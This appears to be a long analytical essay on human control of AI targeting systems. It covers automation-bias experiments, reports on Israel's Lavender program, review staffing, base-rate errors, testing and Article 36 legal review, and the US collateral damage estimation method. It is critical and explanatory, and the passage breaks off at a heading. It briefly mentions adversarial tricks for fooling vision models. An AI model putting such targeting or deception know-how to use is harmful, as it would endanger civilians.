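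The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Civilians barely reacted to the description. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally likely to be wrong under either description, so the label was no guide to its accuracy. The cadets had no way of knowing this, and an officer who is told that a system is "extensively tested" but never sees the results is in the same position.

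The study doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The academy selects its students, fewer than half of those invited took part, and three years separated the two surveys. Cadets are also not serving staff officers, and Kahn and colleagues want the experiment repeated with sergeants and mid-career officers.

### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Unlike the participants in these experiments, members of a targeting staff have trained for the work, can consult colleagues and a legal adviser, and can often check a second source. But they also work under pressures that an experiment lacks, such as fatigue, fear for their own troops, and superiors who want more targets.

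The biggest difference between the experiments and real use is probably how often the machine is wrong. Bad advice was as common as good advice in the experiments, but a system in service should be right far more often, so a reviewer sees many correct recommendations before a bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool whose accuracy is constantly high than with one whose accuracy varies. Reviewers of an accurate targeting system may therefore miss a larger share of its mistakes than the laboratory rates suggest, although there are fewer mistakes to catch.

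Distrust of machines on moral questions could make people less likely to defer to AI recommendations. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in ethical military decisions, found that participants often doubted an AI adviser's moral understanding, and none of those it advised mentioned following it blindly. But these findings are self-reports, and the questions participants faced were openly moral. A screen that shows "launcher, 0.87" presents a decision to kill as a question of identifying an object, and people are much more willing to defer to a machine on that kind of question.

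These experiments show that people often follow a machine's bad advice even when they have formed their own view first and nobody is ordering them to agree, though the percentages can't be transferred to a real staff. An army can also write deference into its procedures by instructing staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues point out that the resulting errors then come from the organisation, not from the individual operator's bias.

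### Lavender

Israel's army has used several programs to find targets in Gaza. Habsora, or "the Gospel", suggests buildings and other objects, while Lavender marks people. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call, revealed Lavender and a companion program, Where's Daddy?, which tracked the marked people so that the army could bomb them once they entered their family homes. Abraham traced the idea to a 2021 book by "Brigadier General Y.S.", whom he identified as the commander of the intelligence unit 8200. The book proposed a machine that would remove the "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets.

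Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who had served in the war and worked directly with AI that generated targets, told Abraham that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior members. In the first weeks of the war, the army reportedly let officers adopt these lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the machine had chosen a name. One officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The officers knew that the system made errors in roughly 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants, or none. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) notes that the 10 per cent figure comes from an internal assessment that nobody has independently audited.

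Three people familiar with the systems told the Washington Post, as The Jerusalem Post relays, that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant. Sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise the score. Frequent changes of address or phone number could also raise it, though people fleeing bombing make such changes too. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli army in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview on the German news site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss a scale from 1 to 100 with an adjustable threshold. Lowering such a threshold can add thousands of people to the list in one step.

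The army denies most of this. In its April 2024 statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. The army adds detail to its account of analysts, approving officers and a commander in a longer explanation, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026. It says that the analyst must examine the basis for each target independently, that each attack needs its own assessment of military advantage and expected civilian harm, and that neither Habsora nor Lavender may be the sole basis for a target.

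In much of this dispute, the army describes what its procedures require, while the officers describe what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Both can be true, because an army can require independent examination while its staff spend 20 seconds on each name. But the accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender predicted who was a militant. The Washington Post's sources support Abraham's, although outsiders can't tell whether the two groups of sources overlap. The army's explanation contains no review times, refusal rates or error rates. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute, points out that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems.

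In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. Drawing on the Washington Post's later reporting, they suggest that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that commanders had accepted. They are right to be cautious, because the 20-second figure is one officer's estimate of their own work, not a measured average. But their explanation would not show that the reviewers were in control. If commanders accepted a known error rate and told staff to proceed, the reviewers were carrying out a policy. "Automation bias" may then be the wrong diagnosis, since an officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and approves them all because the army permits it, is not overestimating the machine's accuracy.

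Commentators disagree about what the software was for. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, argues that AI gave mass bombardment the appearance of thousands of legally defensible decisions. Neustein (2026), in the opinion article *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, calls reliance on Lavender inevitable. The best case for such tools is the army's explanation that tens of thousands of Hamas militants were hidden among civilians and that there was far more data than analysts could sort by hand. This is a good argument for using software to search the data, but it doesn't justify checking the results only briefly.

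### How many people a proper check needs

Twenty seconds may be enough to sign off a file that several analysts have already examined, but it is too short for anyone to read the evidence for the first time. The table shows the staffing that different standards would require at 1,000 proposed targets a day, about the number of daily strikes widely cited for the war with Iran. It assumes that each reviewer can do six hours of concentrated checking a day. The half-hour standard is an illustration, not a legal minimum.

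| Time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | Reviewers needed | Targets that ten reviewers can check in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 | 10,800 |
| 5 minutes | 83 | 14 | 720 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 84 | 120 |
| 30 minutes each by two people | 1,000 | 167 | 60 |

A half-hour check takes 90 times as long as a 20-second one, so a command that wants half-hour checks must hire more reviewers, propose fewer targets or let targets wait for review. The 20-person cell from the US Army's Maven exercises could spend about seven minutes on each of 1,000 targets if all 20 people did nothing else.

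Lavender generated at least 37,000 recommendations within six weeks, or about 880 a day, according to the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point. Spending half an hour on each would have taken 440 person-hours a day, or 74 reviewers working about six hours each. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* describes a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts. They had other work, but 74 reviewers were not obviously more than an army of that size could provide. The officer who spent 20 seconds on a target also told Abraham of doing "dozens of them every day", as quoted by TRT World. Sixty checks of that length take 20 minutes. The number of targets alone therefore doesn't explain why the checks were so short, and it is more likely that the army did not ask for longer ones.

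### Remedies

More time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, but most still deferred to the AI because the image no longer showed the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both tighter time limits and worse pictures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time. A limit on the number of targets per reviewer is still worth having, because none of the other remedies can work at a high tempo without it.

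A reviewer can check a recommendation against an independent second source, meaning one that would probably not make the same mistake as the first. None of the three experiments tested whether this helps, so the argument for it is based on reasoning alone. In the example of the truck by the farm road, a patrol that sees the vehicle is an independent source. A second program that reads the same drone video could repeat the first program's mistake, and a database that copied its entry from the first program would contain the same mistake.

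Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Their own results give some reason to doubt that deliberating first is enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke. Still, recording an analyst's view first lets the command count how often analysts change their minds after seeing the AI's advice, and how often the change was a mistake.

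Commands could also require written reasons for both approvals and refusals, because requiring them only for refusals pushes staff towards approval. A useful reason would cite evidence other than the score. Staff might still paste the same sentence into every file. On explanations supplied by the software, Kahn and colleagues cite research in which designs that made users verify an output themselves worked best, while simplistic or overly demanding explanations could increase misplaced trust.

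Seeded false targets have a precedent in airport security, where software inserts fictitious weapons into X-ray images of luggage to test screeners and keep them alert. People overlook what they seldom see. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets that appeared in half of the images, but 30 per cent of targets that appeared in one image in a hundred. A targeting staff could insert known civilians or harmless vehicles into its list and measure how many its reviewers approve. This would show what share of wrong recommendations the human check stops, a figure missing from the debate about Lavender. The software would have to block the inserted entries before they could reach a weapon.

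The evidence that training helps is encouraging but indirect. The West Point cadets made fewer errors, but no experiment has given some soldiers a course and others none. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve reflects overconfidence, a short introduction to AI could make matters worse by moving people from ignorance to the middle of the curve. Practice on the actual system that exposes its known failures and gives immediate feedback seems more likely to help than a general course on AI.

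### People without AI also make mistakes

Defenders of these tools reply that critics compare AI-assisted staffs with an unrealistic ideal of human judgment. People under pressure also misidentify targets. In Holbrook and colleagues' laboratory, more than a quarter of participants' first answers were wrong, before any input from the robot. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, the Israeli army said its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process".

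This reply is right to compare a staff that uses the software with one that doesn't. A fair test would give both the same cases and count each staff's mistakes. The Israeli army could have run such a test on old cases whose outcome it knows, but its public explanation doesn't report one to support its claim about accuracy.

Even if the software lowered the error rate, it could increase the number of wrong targets, because it produces more targets overall. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's military, said that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Habsora produced 100 in a day during the fighting of May 2021. If unaided analysts were wrong about one target in five and analysts using Habsora about one in ten (both rates are invented for illustration), the old method would have produced ten wrong targets in a year and the new one ten in a day.

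## Certainty about a target: error rates, testing and legal review

The law on attacks sets no maximum error rate. Attackers must do what is feasible to verify a target. If doubt remains, Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I requires them to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52(3) requires them to presume that a house, school or place of worship is not serving a military purpose. Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers these duties.

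### How sure an attacker must be

Read literally, the rule would forbid an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt. Michael Schmitt, a professor of international law, rejects this reading in *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, arguing that the drafters never intended it. States have used several looser standards. A rules-of-engagement card for US troops in Iraq required "reasonable certainty", the British manual on the law of armed conflict refers to "substantial doubt", and the United States has demanded "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes. An officer who is fairly sure of a target but has one good reason to hesitate might satisfy the Iraq standard but would fail the counterterrorism one.

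The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that there was no legal presumption of civilian status. According to the older text, reproduced in a companion post on Articles of War, such a presumption would demand a certainty that "would not account for the realities of war". Articles of War recounts that members of Congress pressed for a clear statement of the presumption, and the Pentagon added one in a July 2023 revision. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible steps to verify the target.

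Schmitt welcomes the change but thinks no fixed threshold can work. In his view, an attacker may accept more doubt when the target would be more valuable if correctly identified, and less when a mistake would cause more harm. He points out that the rule of proportionality already balances advantage against harm in a similar way, and that disciplined forces make this assessment intuitively.

This means a civilian mistaken for a senior commander could lawfully be attacked on weaker evidence than a civilian mistaken for a driver, although neither has done anything to lose protection. The target's value would also count twice, first lowering the evidence required and then, under proportionality, raising the civilian harm allowed. Urgency is a better reason for accepting doubt, since a patrol under fire can't collect the evidence that a planner could gather in a week. The ICRC guidance that Schmitt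 cites in support mentions urgency, the available intelligence and the harm from a mistake, but its examples don't include the target's value, which the US manual does mention.

### What a flag means when fighters are rare

Under any of these standards, an attacker needs some idea of how likely an identification is to be right, which the software's accuracy alone doesn't provide.

Suppose a city has 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 are fighters. A classifier flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilians. It therefore flags 900 fighters and 4,950 of the 99,000 civilians. Only about 15 per cent of the 5,850 people on the resulting list are fighters. The classifier has worked as its tests predicted, but civilians outnumber fighters so heavily that even a small error rate puts more civilians than fighters on the list.

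Before anyone runs the classifier, the odds that a given person is a fighter are 1 to 99. The classifier flags 90 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, so a fighter is 18 times as likely as a civilian to be flagged. A flag therefore raises the odds to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15 per cent.

A second, independent source of equal quality multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 324 to 99, or about 77 per cent. It confirms 810 of the 900 fighters and only about 248 of the 4,950 civilians. Requiring both sources misses 190 of the city's 1,000 fighters, up from 100 with the first source alone. A second reading of the same feed flags the same 5,850 people, so the share of fighters stays at 15 per cent.

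Real sources often fall between these extremes. If the second source repeats half of the first one's mistakes about civilians, perhaps because both treat frequent changes of phone as suspicious, the list contains 810 fighters and 2,475 civilians. Only about 25 per cent of the names are then fighters, even though two sources agree on every name.

The table uses the same classifier in places with different shares of fighters.

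| Share of fighters among those screened | Share of fighters after one flag | After two independent flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |

The same software can thus be quite reliable on a front line that most civilians have left and badly unreliable in a city behind it. An error rate such as the 10 per cent reported for Lavender is also ambiguous until we know which group it refers to. In the worked example, the classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians, but about 85 per cent of the people it flags are civilians.

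The example assumes that everyone is clearly a fighter or a civilian. In wars against armed groups, a person's status is often disputed. The Reiss Center on Law and Security, a research centre at New York University, notes that such groups have no formal equivalent of army membership and that their members may wear no uniform. States infer membership from what people do for the group. If testers use the same inferences to decide which flags were correct, a low error rate may show only that the software's results match the analysts' judgments.

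### What a confidence score adds

Calibration also depends on the mix of objects. Suppose the model that gave the truck by the farm road a score of 0.87 was well calibrated on test images in which half the vehicles were launchers. If only one such truck in 50 is a launcher in this farming district, the same score means a chance of about 12 per cent. In the test, the starting odds were even, so the score meant odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or 6.7 to 1. In the farming district, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so the same score means odds of 6.7 to 49. Engineers can correct a score for this if they know the local mix, but in a war they often have to guess it.

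A well-tested score is still useful evidence. An officer can use it to decide which of two blurred images to examine again, and can combine it with a patrol's report or an intercepted message. But the officer has to judge all the available information, including information the model did not process. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will weaken if states treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

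*Deciding under algorithms* (Geairon, 2026) argues that the software changes what a commander can foresee, though not the legal rules themselves. This can make a commander's duties heavier. If the map on the screen showed a school beside the targeted truck, the commander can hardly claim later that nobody could have known about it.

A score of 77 per cent, even if accurate, would be a poor basis for a general policy. An army that attacked everyone on the doubly confirmed list would attack about 248 civilians, and could calculate that number beforehand. Schmitt's approach might allow an attack at that level of certainty in a single urgent case with a very valuable target, but it does not support applying the same level to a thousand names.

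### What is known about accuracy

Few accuracy figures from real forces are public. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for Maven's algorithms, whose accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in snow. Engineers have changed the models since then, so these figures don't apply to the system US forces used against Iran.

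Research from 2025 mostly identifies kinds of failure without measuring how often they happen in the field. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that armed forces, including Israel's in Gaza, have used undertested systems to recommend targets despite evidence that the systems are inaccurate. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) counts how often language models choose civilian targets in simulated conflicts. It tests the models as planners, so its results provide little evidence about whether a vision model can tell a crane from a launcher.

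### How live data breaks a tested system

Even a good test result describes a particular model on particular data. In the field, both can change.

Target records go out of date, and outdated data reportedly contributed to the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. If one in 20 military buildings on a target list passes into civilian use each year and nobody rechecks the list, about 23 of every 100 entries will be wrong after five years. A vision model may not detect the mistake, since a barracks that has become a school can look the same from above. An effective remedy is to date every entry and require fresh evidence before a strike on an old one.

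Conditions in the field also differ from those in the test. Snow, smoke, a new camera or a different kind of farm truck can lower accuracy, and the model may still attach high scores to its wrong answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, an article by the international lawyer Russell Buchan, describes a hypothetical armed autonomous vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. An average accuracy across all these conditions would hide the difference.

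An opponent can deliberately deceive the model. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, mentions altering a school bus so that a system classifies it as a military transport. Tests on randomly chosen vehicles don't measure this risk, because they estimate how often the model fails by chance, while an enemy looks for a pattern of paint or netting that makes it fail every time.

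Finally, the supplier may update the model after the force has approved it. An update can raise average accuracy and still make the model worse at recognising, say, ambulances at night. If the testers look only at the average, they will approve the change.

### What testing has to show

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 addresses several of these problems for the weapons it covers. Testers must look for unexpected behaviour and test any later change to the system to check that "critical safety features have not been degraded". For an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, monitoring must cover its use, data inputs and surroundings. The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly, which helps them fix faults but creates more versions to test.

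US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, contains no numerical standard. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so the numbers, if they exist, are elsewhere. Without a number for each intended use, an outsider can't tell whether a system passed a demanding test or an easy one. A single number for all weapons would make little sense, because a false alarm from an anti-missile gun at sea and one from a drone over a market have very different consequences.

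Testers need many trials to rule out rare mistakes. If they show a model 300 different civilian vehicles and it makes no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on such vehicles is below about 1 per cent. To get below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000. They also need separate trials for ambulances, for night and for snow, because success with farm trucks at noon is no evidence about those. Even a 1 per cent error rate may be too high, because in the city of 100,000 a model with that rate would put 990 civilians on the list along with 900 fighters.

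Buchan adds that nobody may be able to explain why a neural network succeeds, in which case its good record may be "more luck than judgement". This seems too strong if the record is long and the tests resembled real use, since doctors prescribe some effective drugs without fully knowing how they work. The lack of an explanation matters more when a force moves the system to a new place, because its engineers can't predict which successes will carry over.

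### Legal review under Article 36

Legal reviews also use test results. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies in peacetime and starts with the first study, though Buchan thinks an early review can be lighter than one before purchase or fielding.

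A buyer cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or on another state's review. The reviewer checks whether any specific ban covers the system, then applies general rules, such as those against indiscriminate attacks, to its normal or expected use. The reviewer may reject the system, approve it or approve it with conditions. For Buchan's armed vehicle, the reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the speeds, terrain and weather in which test results support using it.

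For EU members, this review fills a gap left by the EU's AI Act, which does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026). Many states seem to neglect the duty. Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, far fewer than the number of parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel, which are not parties, carry out reviews but do not accept that Article 36 binds them as customary law.

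Whether decision-support systems need legal review depends mainly on how "means of warfare" is defined. Buchan adopts a common definition, which covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that Lavender, Where's Daddy? and Habsora qualify because they help people identify and find targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or guides a ship does not qualify. The United States, however, reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so it could leave a targeting program on a headquarters server unreviewed.

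A program belongs in the legal review if a change in its output can change who or what the force attacks. Lavender meets this test, and so does the software that identified the truck, but a payroll forecast doesn't. The best argument for the narrower practice is that almost everything a headquarters uses contributes to attacks somehow, and lawyers can't review every spreadsheet, but this test sets a workable limit. SIPRI (2025) compares autonomous weapons with AI decision support and discusses reliability and context as sources of unintended harm. A force can examine both sources before it buys either kind of system.

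### Reviewing a system that keeps changing

Unlike a rifle, a vision model may change every week after approval because its supplier retrains it. Buchan argues that Article 36 requires another review only after a material change. Converting software that defends a state's own networks into software that attacks an opponent's would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Others want review throughout a system's life. Articles of War's *CyCon 2026 Series* recommends contracts that provide for tests, audits and continued access to information, so that lawyers can revisit a system when someone updates it, retrains it or moves it to an unforeseen setting.

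Buchan's reading fits the word "new" in the treaty, and a full review every week would soon become a formality. But nobody can tell from a description of an update whether it is material, because a retrained model may have the same purpose and the same display and still make different mistakes. A sensible arrangement would combine the two views by requiring automatic tests after every update, with error limits for each important type of object and setting, and a new legal review whenever a result exceeds a limit or the force changes the system's targets or area of use.

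National practice differs on this point:

- **The United Kingdom** has stated that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review, which on its face is stricter than Buchan's test. It reviews equipment even if another state's forces already use it, and its legal manual also takes likely future changes in the law into account.
- **Australia** published a guide in 2024 that extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including service. Its reviewers can find a weapon generally lawful and attach "employment considerations" for commanders.
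- **The Netherlands**, in a 2017 paper with Switzerland, included a targeting sensor in the review of a missile if the sensor is a critical component of it. The paper treats a method of warfare as the structural way a force uses a weapon, as opposed to the tactics of a particular unit.

Of the three approaches, Australia's is the best suited to models that change in service, but it promises lifelong review in a passage about autonomous weapons, and ranked target lists need the same attention. The US directive requires a new senior approval if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. It is hard to judge how strictly any of these states applies its rules, because they usually keep the reviews secret.

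### Ten days for a legal review

On 28 September 2026, the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, signed a memorandum that shows how the need for scrutiny conflicts with the need for speed. It covers equipment for detecting and stopping drones, and followed a surge of unauthorised flights over US bases. The case for moving quickly is strong, because a base that waits months for permission to use a tested jammer is exposed all that time. In January, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) had already warned of problems with protecting US installations.

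The memorandum generally gives reviewers 10 days to complete a legal review of a counter-drone weapon, counted from the day they have the necessary information. According to the Pentagon's release, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and the services may not repeat a weapons safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. The rules on when troops may use the equipment stay the same. ExecutiveGov adds that non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review, and that officials must use clearances from other services or agencies to speed up their own.

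A "corrected copy" of 5 November kept this approach. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

Ten days may well be enough to review a net launcher or a familiar jammer whose test results are complete. For a system with a learned model, the deadline's effect depends largely on who decides that the reviewers have the information they need. If a lawyer can hold off the start of the ten days until the supplier hands over error rates for birds, light aircraft and hobby drones, the deadline does little harm. If the office that wants the system decides, the lawyer may have to approve or refuse it without those error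 rates.

The incentive to approve requests is more worrying than the deadline. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, but the published accounts mention no similar duty for one who approves. A wrong approval can also cause harm, for instance if a defence system fires at a light aircraft. Requiring reasons for both decisions would be fairer and would take little time.

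The lighter treatment of passive sensors repeats the gap in US reviews of decision support. A sensor cannot shoot anything down, but if its software labels a light aircraft as a drone, the crew of the weapon beside it may fire at the aircraft. Borrowed clearances are risky because the share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, as the table shows. A detector that proved reliable on a desert range where most small flying objects were drones could produce mainly false alarms next to an airport. The other service's test data would still save time, as long as someone checks how many birds, aircraft and drones fly over the new site.

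## Proportionality: what can be calculated and what must be judged

An attacker who is certain of the target must still consider the civilians near it. Suppose the truck by the farm road really is a rocket launcher, and a family lives in the farmhouse beside it. Proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to the family would be excessive compared with the military advantage expected from it. Software can help a lot in predicting that harm, but it is much less clear that it can judge whether the harm is excessive.

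### The parts of the test

The philosopher Zając (2023) divides the proportionality test into estimating the harm, assessing the advantage, and judging whether the harm is excessive.

The harm includes civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian property. Only harm the attacker could expect counts, so a strike that kills more people than anyone could have foreseen may still have been lawful. Lawyers disagree about how far attackers must trace the consequences of a strike. If a strike on a bridge also cuts a city's electricity, some people may die because they can't call an ambulance. Zając argues that attackers must count these deaths. *Collateral Damage Estimation* (2014), from the French joint doctrine centre (CICDE), similarly tells planners to make a particular effort to estimate indirect harm, for instance when a power plant supplies a hospital.

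The military advantage has to be "concrete and direct", which rules out a vague hope of demoralising the enemy. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol, which Zając quotes, limits this advantage to gaining ground and weakening the enemy's forces. The value of either depends on the attacker's plans. A single tank may matter little unless it blocks a road an offensive is about to use.

No treaty gives a number for "excessive", but some cases are clear. Israel's Supreme Court wrote in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings that soldiers may shoot a sniper on his porch even if they also hit a neighbour, but may not bomb the building and harm scores of residents and passers-by. Scholars disagree about the cases in between. According to Zając, Yoram Dinstein reads "excessive" as covering only harm that is disproportionate beyond doubt, while Adil Haque argues on moral grounds that soldiers should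 hold back unless a strike is clearly proportionate. Criminal law is more permissive, since the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court criminalises only "clearly excessive" harm.

The standard for judging a commander comes largely from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which convicted a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had besieged Sarajevo in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003). Its test is whether "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making sensible use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. One incident in the case was the shelling of a football match that soldiers had attended. The judges held that an attack on a crowd of about 200 people, many of them children, would clearly have been excessive even if the attackers had known about the soldiers.

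The phrase "reasonable military commander" comes from a committee that advised the tribunal's prosecutor in 2000 on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee thought a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh the same strike differently, and suggested using the commander's values. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* calls this a relatively subjective standard that leaves commanders significant room for judgment.

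### How armed forces estimate civilian harm

Armed forces had a detailed method for predicting civilian harm long before they used machine learning. The fullest public account is an instruction from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), which sets out five levels of estimation. French doctrine describes the same five levels and says its method is fully interoperable with those of the United States and NATO.

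Analysts first confirm that the target has been identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack. They then look up the distance within which a weapon could harm civilians and draw a zone of that radius around the target. If no civilian building or gathering lies inside the zone, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, they go on to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the weapon usually make the zone smaller.

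1. The analyst uses one large radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the inventory.
2. The analyst considers only precision-guided weapons.
3. The analyst chooses a particular weapon, taking its size and accuracy into account.
4. The analyst considers ways to contain the effects, such as a delayed fuze that lets a bomb bury itself before it explodes.
5. If civilians still remain at risk, the analyst estimates how many the strike will kill or injure.

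Civilians can still be in danger when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, the US radius allows up to a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds for an unprotected person standing at its edge. In France the defence staff chooses the acceptable risk, and the doctrine gives 0.1, 1 and 10 per cent as examples. The size of the zone therefore depends on both the physics of the explosion and a decision about how much danger to civilians is tolerable.

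At the fifth level, US analysts multiply a building's floor area by the share of it inside the zone, the usual number of people per 1,000 square feet, and a casualty factor of either 1 or 0.25. Suppose the farmhouse has two floors, each 40 by 30 feet, for a total of 2,400 square feet, and half of it lies in the zone. With 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure), three people are at risk. The estimate is three casualties if any corner of the house falls within the inner half of the radius, where the factor is 1, and 0.75 if the house touches only the outer half, where the factor is 0.25.

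Moving the aimpoint by a metre can therefore quadruple the estimate, even though the danger to the family barely changes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against presenting such an estimate as a precise "casualty count".

The method also leaves out malfunctioning weapons, passers-by whose presence analysts can't predict, and secondary explosions. Secondary explosions matter at the farm because a loaded launcher carries its own explosives. According to a footnote in the US instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. If the truck is actually a crane, its driver is a civilian, but the estimate does not count him.

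### What software can add

Software can perform these steps much faster and use better data. It could use drone video and phone signals to estimate how many people are in a particular house on a given night, instead of relying on a standard population density.

| Question | What software can estimate | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is near the target? | Residents, usual movements, active phones | People passing by or without a phone |
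| What will the weapon do? | Blast, fragments, damage to buildings | Malfunctions and secondary explosions |
| Would another weapon or time do less harm? | Expected casualties for each option | How much risk of losing the target to accept |
| What will the strike achieve? | The chance of destroying the target | What its destruction is worth to the campaign |
| Is the harm excessive? | Whether the estimate exceeds a set number | Whether that number is right |

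Suppose the rocket battery can destroy the launcher now, with three expected casualties. The smaller bomb would arrive in nine minutes and reduce expected casualties to 0.75, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the truck will have left. In two hours the family will go out to the fields and the number will be close to zero, but the chance that the truck will have left rises to 50 per cent. A program can set out these options in seconds. To choose between them, someone has to know whether the launcher threatens a crowded town or an empty depot, and decide how much weight to give a lower risk to the family.

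Expressing the advantage in lives would make the comparison easier, but Zając notes that commanders can rarely say how many people a strike will save. Even when they can, how to weigh those lives against civilian deaths is disputed. Zając recounts a case from the legal scholar Gary Solis, in which an American captain under fire, with two wounded men, fired missiles at a building he knew contained a mother and her child. The philosopher Thomas Hurka would weigh soldiers' and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally. On that view, the captain's choice was acceptable if the strike saved both men, but it would not have been acceptable if two mothers and four children had been inside.

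### Whether software could judge what is excessive

Many critics of military AI conclude that nobody can automate proportionality. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. To weigh harm against advantage, software needs either a common scale or a set of correctly decided examples.
2. No agreed scale or set of examples exists.
3. The advantage also depends on plans and circumstances that nobody can list completely in advance.
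4. The law places the duty on people who plan or decide upon attacks, and they must be able to defend their judgment.
5. So software cannot make the judgment.

Commanders don't have an agreed scale either, yet most would agree about the sniper on his porch and the bombed apartment building. A model trained on their past decisions might match their judgments just as often, but if those decisions were too permissive, the model's would be too. Engineers can check whether a vision model identified a truck correctly by sending someone to look, but they can't check a judgment of excessiveness this way, because inspecting the damage doesn't show how much harm would have been acceptable.

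The premise about circumstances is stronger in a fast-moving battle than in, say, the defence of a ship on the open sea, where a commander can foresee most of what matters. The premise about duty shows that a commander who adopts a program's answer must be able to defend it as their own, which is hard if they don't know what value the program assigned to a civilian life. It doesn't show that the answer would be wrong. The argument as a whole shows that any answer rests on a valuation that came from people, whether they wrote it down as a number or left it implicit in the training data, but it doesn't prove that software could never produce acceptable answers.

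### The case for better estimates

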